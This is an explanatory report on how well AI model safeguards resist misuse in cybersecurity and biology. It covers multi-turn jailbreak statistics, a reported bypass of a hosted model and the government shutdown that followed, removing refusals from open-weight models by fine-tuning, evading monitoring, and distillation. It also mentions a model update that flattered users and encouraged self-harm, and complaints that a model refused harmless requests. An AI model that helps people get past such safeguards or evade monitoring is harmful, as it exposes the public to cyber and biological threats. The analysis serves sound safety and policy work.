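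Evidence from criminals also points to weak protection in cybersecurity. Cisco's Talos intelligence group studied AI chat histories and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels used mostly closed models to develop attacks and find software flaws, and that they got past the safeguards easily. The logs do not show how often the safeguards succeed, because they come only from hackers who exposed their own records, and attempts that ended in a refusal or a ban may have left fewer records.

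### Cisco's tests

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at the networking and security company Cisco had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. The Next Web's summary of that story also cited attack success rates of 8 to 88 per cent, but those come from a broader study that Cisco had published in May and are not success rates for questions about biological weapons.

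In their May study, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They tried 2,006 single prompts on each model, then an average of 466 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could respond to the model's replies. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against six of the 15 models.

| Model | Single prompt | Longer conversation |
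|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Models that resist a single prompt can do much worse in a conversation. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose ninefold, while that of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell. Settings also matter, as turning on reasoning halved Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in conversation. A company that chooses a model by its score on single prompts may choose one that does poorly in conversation.

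The study provides less evidence about dangerous biology. Its prompts covered many kinds of harmful or unwanted output, from profanity to murder, and most categories received only about five conversational attacks per model. Conley and Chang also chose many prompts because they were hard to resist, and warn that the success rate is not a rate of real harm. They tested base models, without the content filters and custom instructions of a finished product. The percentages therefore mostly reflect refusal training, and a classifier could block some of the answers that Cisco counted as successes.

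The biology test reported in July is closer to the main concern, but The Next Web does not report how many attempts failed or how the researchers judged the answers. An answer can break the developer's rules and still leave out what a weapon-maker needs, or repeat what is in a textbook. The test is therefore good evidence that people can quickly get past these products' refusals, but weak evidence of how much useful help the models gave.

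Cisco also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its report recommends that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", and the findings feed into AI Defense, a product Cisco sells for this purpose, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026). In November, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced that the product would use a model from Anthropic, one of the developers whose models Cisco had tested. These commercial interests are a reason to want independent replication, though UK AISI, which does not sell security products, also found bypasses in every system it tested.

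### What a successful bypass exposes

A jailbreak can make a model less capable, because the model has to deal with the jailbreak as well as the question. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model they tested, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7 per cent. They also found that recall of facts declined least. They advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe.

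For a strong model, most of the hazardous knowledge remains usable after a bypass, but one bypass will not necessarily work in every field. Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on the vast majority of harmful queries in a specific domain. Anthropic's testers were all trying to get answers about weapons of mass destruction, and they did not have to show that the same method would also produce, say, working malware. The distinction may matter little in practice, because other fields tend to have weaker protection. An attacker who can defeat the safeguards on biology can probably get past the others, even if it takes a second bypass.

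A bypass also differs from stealing the model. The attacker gets answers one at a time, and has to know what to ask and recognise a wrong answer. Each question gives the developer another chance to notice. If monitoring has a chance $d$ of catching any one harmful exchange, the chance of catching at least one in a project of $n$ exchanges is

$$1 - (1 - d)^n$$

If the chance $d$ of detecting any one exchange is 1 per cent, a value invented for illustration, a single question will almost certainly go undetected, but a project of 200 questions has an 87 per cent chance of being detected. This calculation assumes that each exchange has an independent chance of detection, which is false if the bypass makes every request look innocent.

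### Slow, costly and detectable

Developers do not expect to stop every bypass. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually find new methods once old ones stop working. A more realistic aim is to make a bypass slow to find, expensive to use and likely to be noticed. This works best against people with little skill or patience, who are also the people Sharma and colleagues worry about most, because a model could help them do work they could not otherwise do.

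Delay also benefits society. UK AISI points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so less careful developers will eventually offer the same ability with weaker safeguards. Strong protection on the leading models can create what the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", a period between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can easily use it. Governments and companies can use that time to fix vulnerable software, for example, or prepare for outbreaks.

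A patient, well-funded attacker is a harder problem. The 100 hours that one tester needed to defeat the exchange classifier amount to two and a half weeks of full-time work, which a state or a wealthy group could easily pay for. Against such an attacker, the speed of detection and repair matters more than the initial delay. If finding a bypass takes $S$ working days and the developer closes it after $L$ working days, an attacker who keeps searching has a working bypass for this share of the time:

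$$\frac{L}{S + L}$$

If an expert needs 12.5 days to find each new bypass and the developer needs five days to close it, the expert has a working bypass 29 per cent of the time. If the developer closes each bypass in one day, the figure falls to 7 per cent, but ten experts who could divide the search perfectly would raise it to 44 per cent. If the developer never notices, the attacker needs only one bypass.

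Such an attacker can also prepare questions in advance and ask them all while the bypass works. Repairing the safeguard stops further questions, but the attacker keeps the answers. A well-funded group may also have its own specialists, who can fill gaps in the answers and spot mistakes. Specialists would gain less from the model than beginners would, but they would be better able to use its answers.

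## What happened when a bypass of Claude Fable 5 was reported?

The models in those tests stayed in service regardless of what the testers found. But in June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, within two days of its release. By the next day, the US government had placed the model under export controls and Anthropic had switched it off for everyone.

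### One model with two access levels

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. In the system card that sets out its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. The company offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software.

Fable 5 and Mythos differ mainly in their classifiers. If Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. The API refuses these requests by default, but developers can choose to have the weaker model answer them. At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In the rest, Fable users got effectively the same performance as Mythos users.

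Anthropic can also remove safeguards for one field at a time. Glasswing partners received the model without its cyber safeguards, while a planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. The single-point-of-failure argument therefore applies only partly to this design. One set of weights holds all the knowledge, but each field has its own classifiers, so a bypass in one field will not necessarily work in another.

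Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it calls this band of low-risk requests a "safety margin". The margin partly defends against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets just past the boundary reaches only low-risk requests, not the dangerous ones. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model, and users noticed. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that the model refused even to read a blog post, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

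### The evidence before release

Several groups had attacked the cyber safeguards before the launch. The results below come from the system card, as SC Media reported them.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two bypasses that each worked on one simpler task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
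| 10a Labs, using Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards | 20 hours | Failed to produce ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs, using Opus 4.8 behind an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | Exploited one flaw in the Firefox browser; no universal jailbreak |
| UK AISI, using the final version | About two days | A bypass for single questions within hours, later extended to some multi-step work; no complete long attack |

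A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak sounds like more than it is. If testers find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every $h$ hours, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is

$$e^{-1000/h}$$

This falls to 5 per cent only when $h$ is about 330. The bounty is therefore good evidence against a universal jailbreak that takes 50 or 100 hours to find, but weak evidence against one that takes 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person. It also provides little evidence about attackers more skilled than the people who entered.

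UK AISI's result is more worrying because its staff are specialists and made progress quickly. The institute warned that its window was short and its methods newly adapted, so the hours it needed are not a measure of how Fable 5's safeguards compare with those of other models. In one internal comparison, Fable 5 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. An automated attacker with 400 turns, which could go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it, succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8, on mostly simple tasks.

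Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was "likely impossible" to completely prevent universal jailbreaks. To help it catch new jailbreaks, the company began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers would submit their most advanced models for government testing before release. The order was voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing system, as Axios' *Scoop* notes. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

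Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a cloud provider that sells access to its models, called administration officials on Thursday night about its researchers' findings. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw it and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. Both could be true if officials gave few specifics in the morning's calls, but neither side has published a record of them.

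The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington. It required a licence to export the two models or to give any foreign national access to them, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Willison (2026), a software developer, had left a script running to see when the model would stop responding, and he lost access at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

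The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July after more than 18 days offline.

### How serious was the bypass?

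Both sides broadly agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. They disagree over what this implied about the model's other abilities.

Officials believed Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. They did not see other companies' models as comparable threats because they believed none was as capable. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Another official called the export controls a last resort.

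Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls that day that the bypass was narrow, and the company's later tests support this. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If these results are correct, an attacker gained nothing from Fable 5 that other models could not already provide.

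Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and once advised on an international agreement on dual-use technology exports, read the Amazon report and reached a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she denied that the researchers had bypassed the guardrails at all. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They called Anthropic's models "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and pointed out that a comparable OpenAI product had not been restricted.

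These judgements need some qualification. Moussouris received the report from Anthropic, which also ran the comparison that cleared its own model. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over military uses of AI. Senator Mark Warner, who favours stricter oversight of AI, asked whether security concerns or hostility towards Anthropic motivated the order.

The comparison with weaker models showed that Amazon's examples were easy, but not whether the technique would also work on harder ones, and officials had to decide on Friday without knowing. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and places it in the safety margin, among tasks that the classifiers block only out of caution. That description fits the search for vulnerabilities better than it fits the exploit. In the list of cyber uses it published after the model's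 return, Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk work that Fable 5 should refuse. By the company's own categories, then, Fable 5 should have refused to produce the exploit, even if the code itself was commonplace.

The published evidence favors Anthropic and Moussouris's view of how much harm the bypass could do. The officials' case is stronger on timing. A suspension takes effect within hours, whereas Anthropic needed up to 18 days to prepare and agree on a fix. If the technique had turned out to be broad, attackers could have used it during those days.

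Officials also seem to have wanted more certainty than any developer can offer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that no company can probably achieve perfect jailbreak resistance at present, and that recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by late 2025, which supports the first claim.

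### The repair and the severity scale

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure does not show how well the classifier would block other techniques. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

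June's argument had been hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to grade a bypass. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners began to draft one. The early version that Anthropic published, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, scores a technique on four axes:

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
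| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if no fix is expected, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

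Under that last rule, a jailbreak's score depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The rule is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawal achieves little if the ability remains available elsewhere. But it is a poor guide to the total danger, because a competitor can lower a bypass's score just by releasing an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

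If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's technique provided no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. Officials who thought it opened a route to Mythos's special abilities would have rated it much higher. The two sides therefore disagreed about the capability gain, and they could use the scale to settle such a dispute only if someone both trust measured that gain. Anthropic has promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, which would help.

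The scale also covers only cybersecurity. Its breadth axis counts targets and attack types within that field, so a technique that bypassed safeguards on both hacking and virology would score no higher for the virology. But breadth across fields matters most for the single-point-of-failure argument.

### How the safeguards changed afterwards

Later versions kept the design and narrowed what it blocks. At launch, Fable 5 sent almost every biology question to the weaker model because Anthropic had not built a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous biology from the rest. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. Switches to a weaker model on biology questions then fell by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms or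 laboratory results. Professional biologists gained little, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which was by then Opus 5.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and relaxed the cyber safeguards. It let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Opus 5 already allowed, so the general kind of work that had alarmed officials in June was now permitted. Riskier dual-use work stayed blocked. Some users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

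The model had also become better at cyber tasks, so Anthropic widened the safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 nevertheless reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5. It also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but "critical" is the top level of the new scale, so this does not rule out a bypass one level down.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still uses the same underlying model as its Mythos counterpart and keeps strong cyber and biology safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations that need the blocked abilities to apply for Mythos through expanded verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Over five months, the company came to rely less on blocking whole subjects and more on verifying its users.

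### Exposed abilities and lost service

According to the single-point-of-failure argument, a bypass in one field will open the others. Some officials apparently feared this. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS, in an interview by Sy and Hudgins, that they worried about users getting around the safeguards against bioweapons as well as those against cyberattacks. The parts of the Amazon report that Anthropic and Moussouris describe concern only software, and only abilities that other models already had. So the exposure was small and, as far as anyone has shown, confined to one field. This does not refute the argument, because nobody has reported trying the technique on biology.

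All users lost Fable 5 at once, including doctors, programmers and students whose work had nothing to do with the dispute about software vulnerabilities that caused the loss. Mythos 5 also became unavailable, although its users had permission to work without the safeguards that the bypass concerned. As a result, the people defending critical software lost their best tool.

Abroad, the shutdown became an argument for independence from American technology. Bruno Retaillau, a former French interior minister, warned that a country relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight", and the British MP Al Carns said hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable.

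A backup model helps in this kind of outage, and Anthropic's customers could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening. A model from another American company would have protected them against an order aimed at Anthropic, but perhaps not against one aimed at the whole industry. Better identity checks would also have limited the damage. The order covered foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. Mythos 5 returned four days before the controls ended because the government could approve a known group of organisations to use it.

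How often such outages happen depends on what kind of bypass triggers a shutdown. The earlier formula for the share of time an attacker has a working bypass also gives the share of time a model is offline, if $S$ is now the average number of days in service before a report forces a shutdown and $L$ is the length of the shutdown. If $L$ is 18 days and a report forces a shutdown after every 60 days of service (a number invented for illustration), the model would be offline 23 per cent of the time. If only a universal jailbreak led to a shutdown, and one was found every two years, the model would be offline about 2 per cent of the time.

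The shutdown also depended on Anthropic and its cloud partners controlling every server through which the public could reach Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 produced the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Its weights were already on other people's computers, so a U.S. government order could not have switched off those copies.

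## What changes when anyone can download the model?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the off switch, its own classifiers, its view of how people use the model, and any guarantee that the refusals will stay in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists these losses among the main reasons why open-weight models are hard to make safe.

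### What the developer gives up

A developer can publish classifiers along with the weights. This helps honest companies that build products on the model, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable. Anthropic's testers needed tens of hours to defeat the classifiers on its hosted model, whereas someone running a downloaded model could just turn its classifiers off.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it with further training. On a hosted model, a user can try to talk the model out of refusing but cannot change its weights. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards trained away, so a misuser may not have to do the training. Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only aim to make removal difficult.

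Some recent open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests to begin with. CAISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, let it help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those on the American models it was compared with.

The developer also can't monitor how people use a downloaded model. In the earlier example, the developer of a hosted model had an 87 per cent chance of noticing a project of 200 questions. That chance falls to zero when the project runs on a private copy, however long it lasts.

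Finally, the developer cannot recall the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If someone found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

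Hardware still limits who can run the largest models privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. But someone who wants to misuse a model can rent the hardware, or use whichever company hosting open-weight models monitors its users least. Models small enough to run on a home graphics card also catch up with the best AI systems within a year, according to a 2025 estimate in *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI.

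### Hosted fine-tuning and staged release

Hosted fine-tuning is one option between keeping a model closed and publishing it. Customers train the model further on the developer's servers but never receive the weights. This gives a hospital or a law firm much of the benefit of an open-weight model. It also brings back some of the danger of tampering, and several studies that Casper and colleagues cite produced harmful behaviour through such services. Unlike with an open-weight model, however, the developer can inspect the customer's training data, test the altered model, keep its classifiers running and end the service.

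Another option is staged release, in which the developer offers partial access and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI offered the model through its own apps and API in late October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. That left less than two weeks, which is enough time to notice an obvious fault but not to find a bypass that takes specialists months.

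A staged release protects people only if the developer is willing to halt it. British and American government testers evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, before the company released its weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed, and Moonshot then published the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

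Since a release is permanent, a developer needs to know both how the model behaves at release and how other people could modify it. OpenAI tried to assess the effects of such modifications before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train the model further but not build a similar one from scratch.

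They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and to make better use of a web browser. In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

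Wallace and colleagues compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might extract from the hosted product.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit biological knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On a set of tests from SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average, and gpt-oss was three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, with a browser. The altered gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

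The extra training helped much less in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose only within the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, which require a chain of steps, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Many of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with hacking.

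OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains why the company released the models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. Another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

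This is a much better test than counting how often the published model refuses, because refusals are the first thing an attacker would remove. But it may not show the worst case. The training sets were fairly small and the tools simple, and the researchers did not try putting back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not modify rival open-weight models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over them. The reassuring result also applies to only one model from 2025, and attackers can now start from far stronger ones.

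Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the figures from the launch post. Moonshot had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, partly because of security material mixed in with general data. It removed such material and compared the resulting model with a version trained on the unfiltered data. On the company's own test of writing exploits for recent flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0 per cent.

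The failure rate doubled, but a model that solves four tasks out of five is still very good at writing exploits. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how much of the missing skill an attacker could train back in, which is the question Wallace and colleagues asked.

### The best unguarded model sets a limit

Someone looking for harmful help can choose among all the models available. Let $O$ be what the best open-weight model can do with its safeguards removed, and $H$ what the person can get from hosted models in spite of their safeguards. The most help they can get is then

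$$\max(O, H)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, the strongest hosted model could handle tasks up to difficulty 100 without safeguards, and the best open-weight model could handle tasks up to 80. If safeguards limit a misuser of the hosted model to 60, the misuser can switch to the open-weight model, so the available help falls only from 100 to 80. Lowering the hosted limit to 20 would not reduce that help any further. The benefit of hosted safeguards therefore comes from restricting abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

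Comparisons between open and closed models often hide this, because they measure $O$ against a hosted model with its safeguards off. In CAISI's July tests, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building a working exploit. That was the best result for an open-weight model at the time. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on any of 41 tasks involving V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20.

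But those closed models ran without the system-level safeguards that their public versions have. A criminal who could not get past those safeguards might have found Kimi K3 more useful than the better closed models.

Open-weight models have since become much stronger. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack step by step. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, though neither completed the institute's hardest range. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks, that the testers did not need to jailbreak or modify it, and that each successful attack cost about $42.

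Less than five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few approved partners, anyone could download a model that matched it on these ranges.

Safeguards on hosted models can do some good even where the best open-weight model could give the same help, because not everyone looks for the best tool. The hackers in the Talos logs mostly used closed models. Some would presumably switch if those models became stricter, but others would give up or make do with less.

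### How far behind are open-weight models?

The limit would matter less if open-weight models were years behind closed ones, but current estimates put them months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of many benchmarks. On 3 December, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest closed model, Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

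The gap appears to be wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. The institute's December results suggest the gap has stayed about the same since then.

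| Measure | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General index, best American model (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General index, average for January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available at each date | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Short cyber tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
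| Simulated network attacks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

These figures depend on when the gap is measured and which tests are used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so Raschka's figure of three months may be too low.

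Raschka's estimate could also be too short because it counts from a closed model's public release, and companies may have had private models with the same score for some time before then. None of the estimates in the table is specific to biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

### How long can hosted safeguards protect an ability?

Suppose that a hosted model gains a dangerous new ability today and that an open-weight model will have it in six months. Even if the hosted model's safeguards never fail, they keep the ability from misusers for only about six months. If the safeguards may fail earlier, they protect it for less. With a constant risk of a permanent failure, an average life of $m$ months for the safeguards, and open-weight models $L$ months behind, the average period of protection in months is

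$$m\left(1 - e^{-L/m}\right)$$

The table applies this to several invented lifetimes.

| Average life of the safeguards | Open models 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 months | 1.0 months | 1.0 months |
| 12 months | 2.7 months | 4.7 months | 7.6 months |
| 24 months | 2.8 months | 5.3 months | 9.4 months |
| They never fail | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

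A safeguard that lasts a month on average is well worth improving. Once it lasts a year, if open-weight models are six months behind, doubling its life adds only about two and a half weeks of protection, while doubling the lag to a year instead adds nearly three months. A company that wants to protect the public therefore has to care about both jailbreaks and how quickly others reproduce its model's abilities.

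Some protection remains because closed models keep improving too. At any moment, hosted safeguards cover roughly the last six months of progress, which gives defenders an adaptation buffer of about that length.

Six months may be long enough to fix a web browser, but it is very short for replacing old software in a hospital or a power station. Publishing a fix can also help attackers if users receive it late. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost about $1,000.

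### Theft and distillation

The six-month figure applies only when other developers reach an ability through their own work. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the ability with no lag, and publishing the weights ends the lag for everyone else. A government that steals them would probably keep them secret, so the rest of the world might still believe that the hosted safeguards were working.

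The largest models are somewhat harder to steal because of their size. A closed model as big as Kimi K3 would take about eight hours to copy at 100 megabytes a second. If the company limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying it would take a month, which would give the company much more time to notice the theft.

Distillation needs no break-in. It means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer of the student collects questions $x_i$ and the teacher's answers $y_i$, and adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to make those answers as probable as possible:

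$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs does not receive the teacher's weights, but it can gain much of the teacher's skill for less than it would cost to develop that skill independently. To the company hosting the teacher, the traffic looks like ordinary heavy use by customers.

How much distillation contributes to the short lag is disputed. The Chinese-language commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that three American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all pressed the issue of distillation in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's design. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, which suggests that Chinese developers have other ways to advance. The improvement does not show whether Moonshot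 used distillation earlier, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and would have inherited anything K3 learned that way.

Hosted safeguards may make distillation less dangerous, because a student model cannot train on harmful answers that a classifier has blocked. The student could then be strong in general but weaker in the most heavily guarded fields. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. The protection is probably incomplete, because hacking ability depends heavily on general programming skill, which a student can learn from harmless answers.

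### The case for releasing weights

Publishing weights has large benefits, some of which directly serve safety. A researcher who uses a hosted model sees only its answers, but one who has the weights can also measure the model's internal activity and change parts of it to see what happens. Orgad and colleagues used this access to switch off the weights behind harmful answers, and Park and colleagues used it to study how models recognise harm. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed outsiders to do safety research on a model close to the best available. Without such releases, the public would depend on a few companies to investigate their own products.

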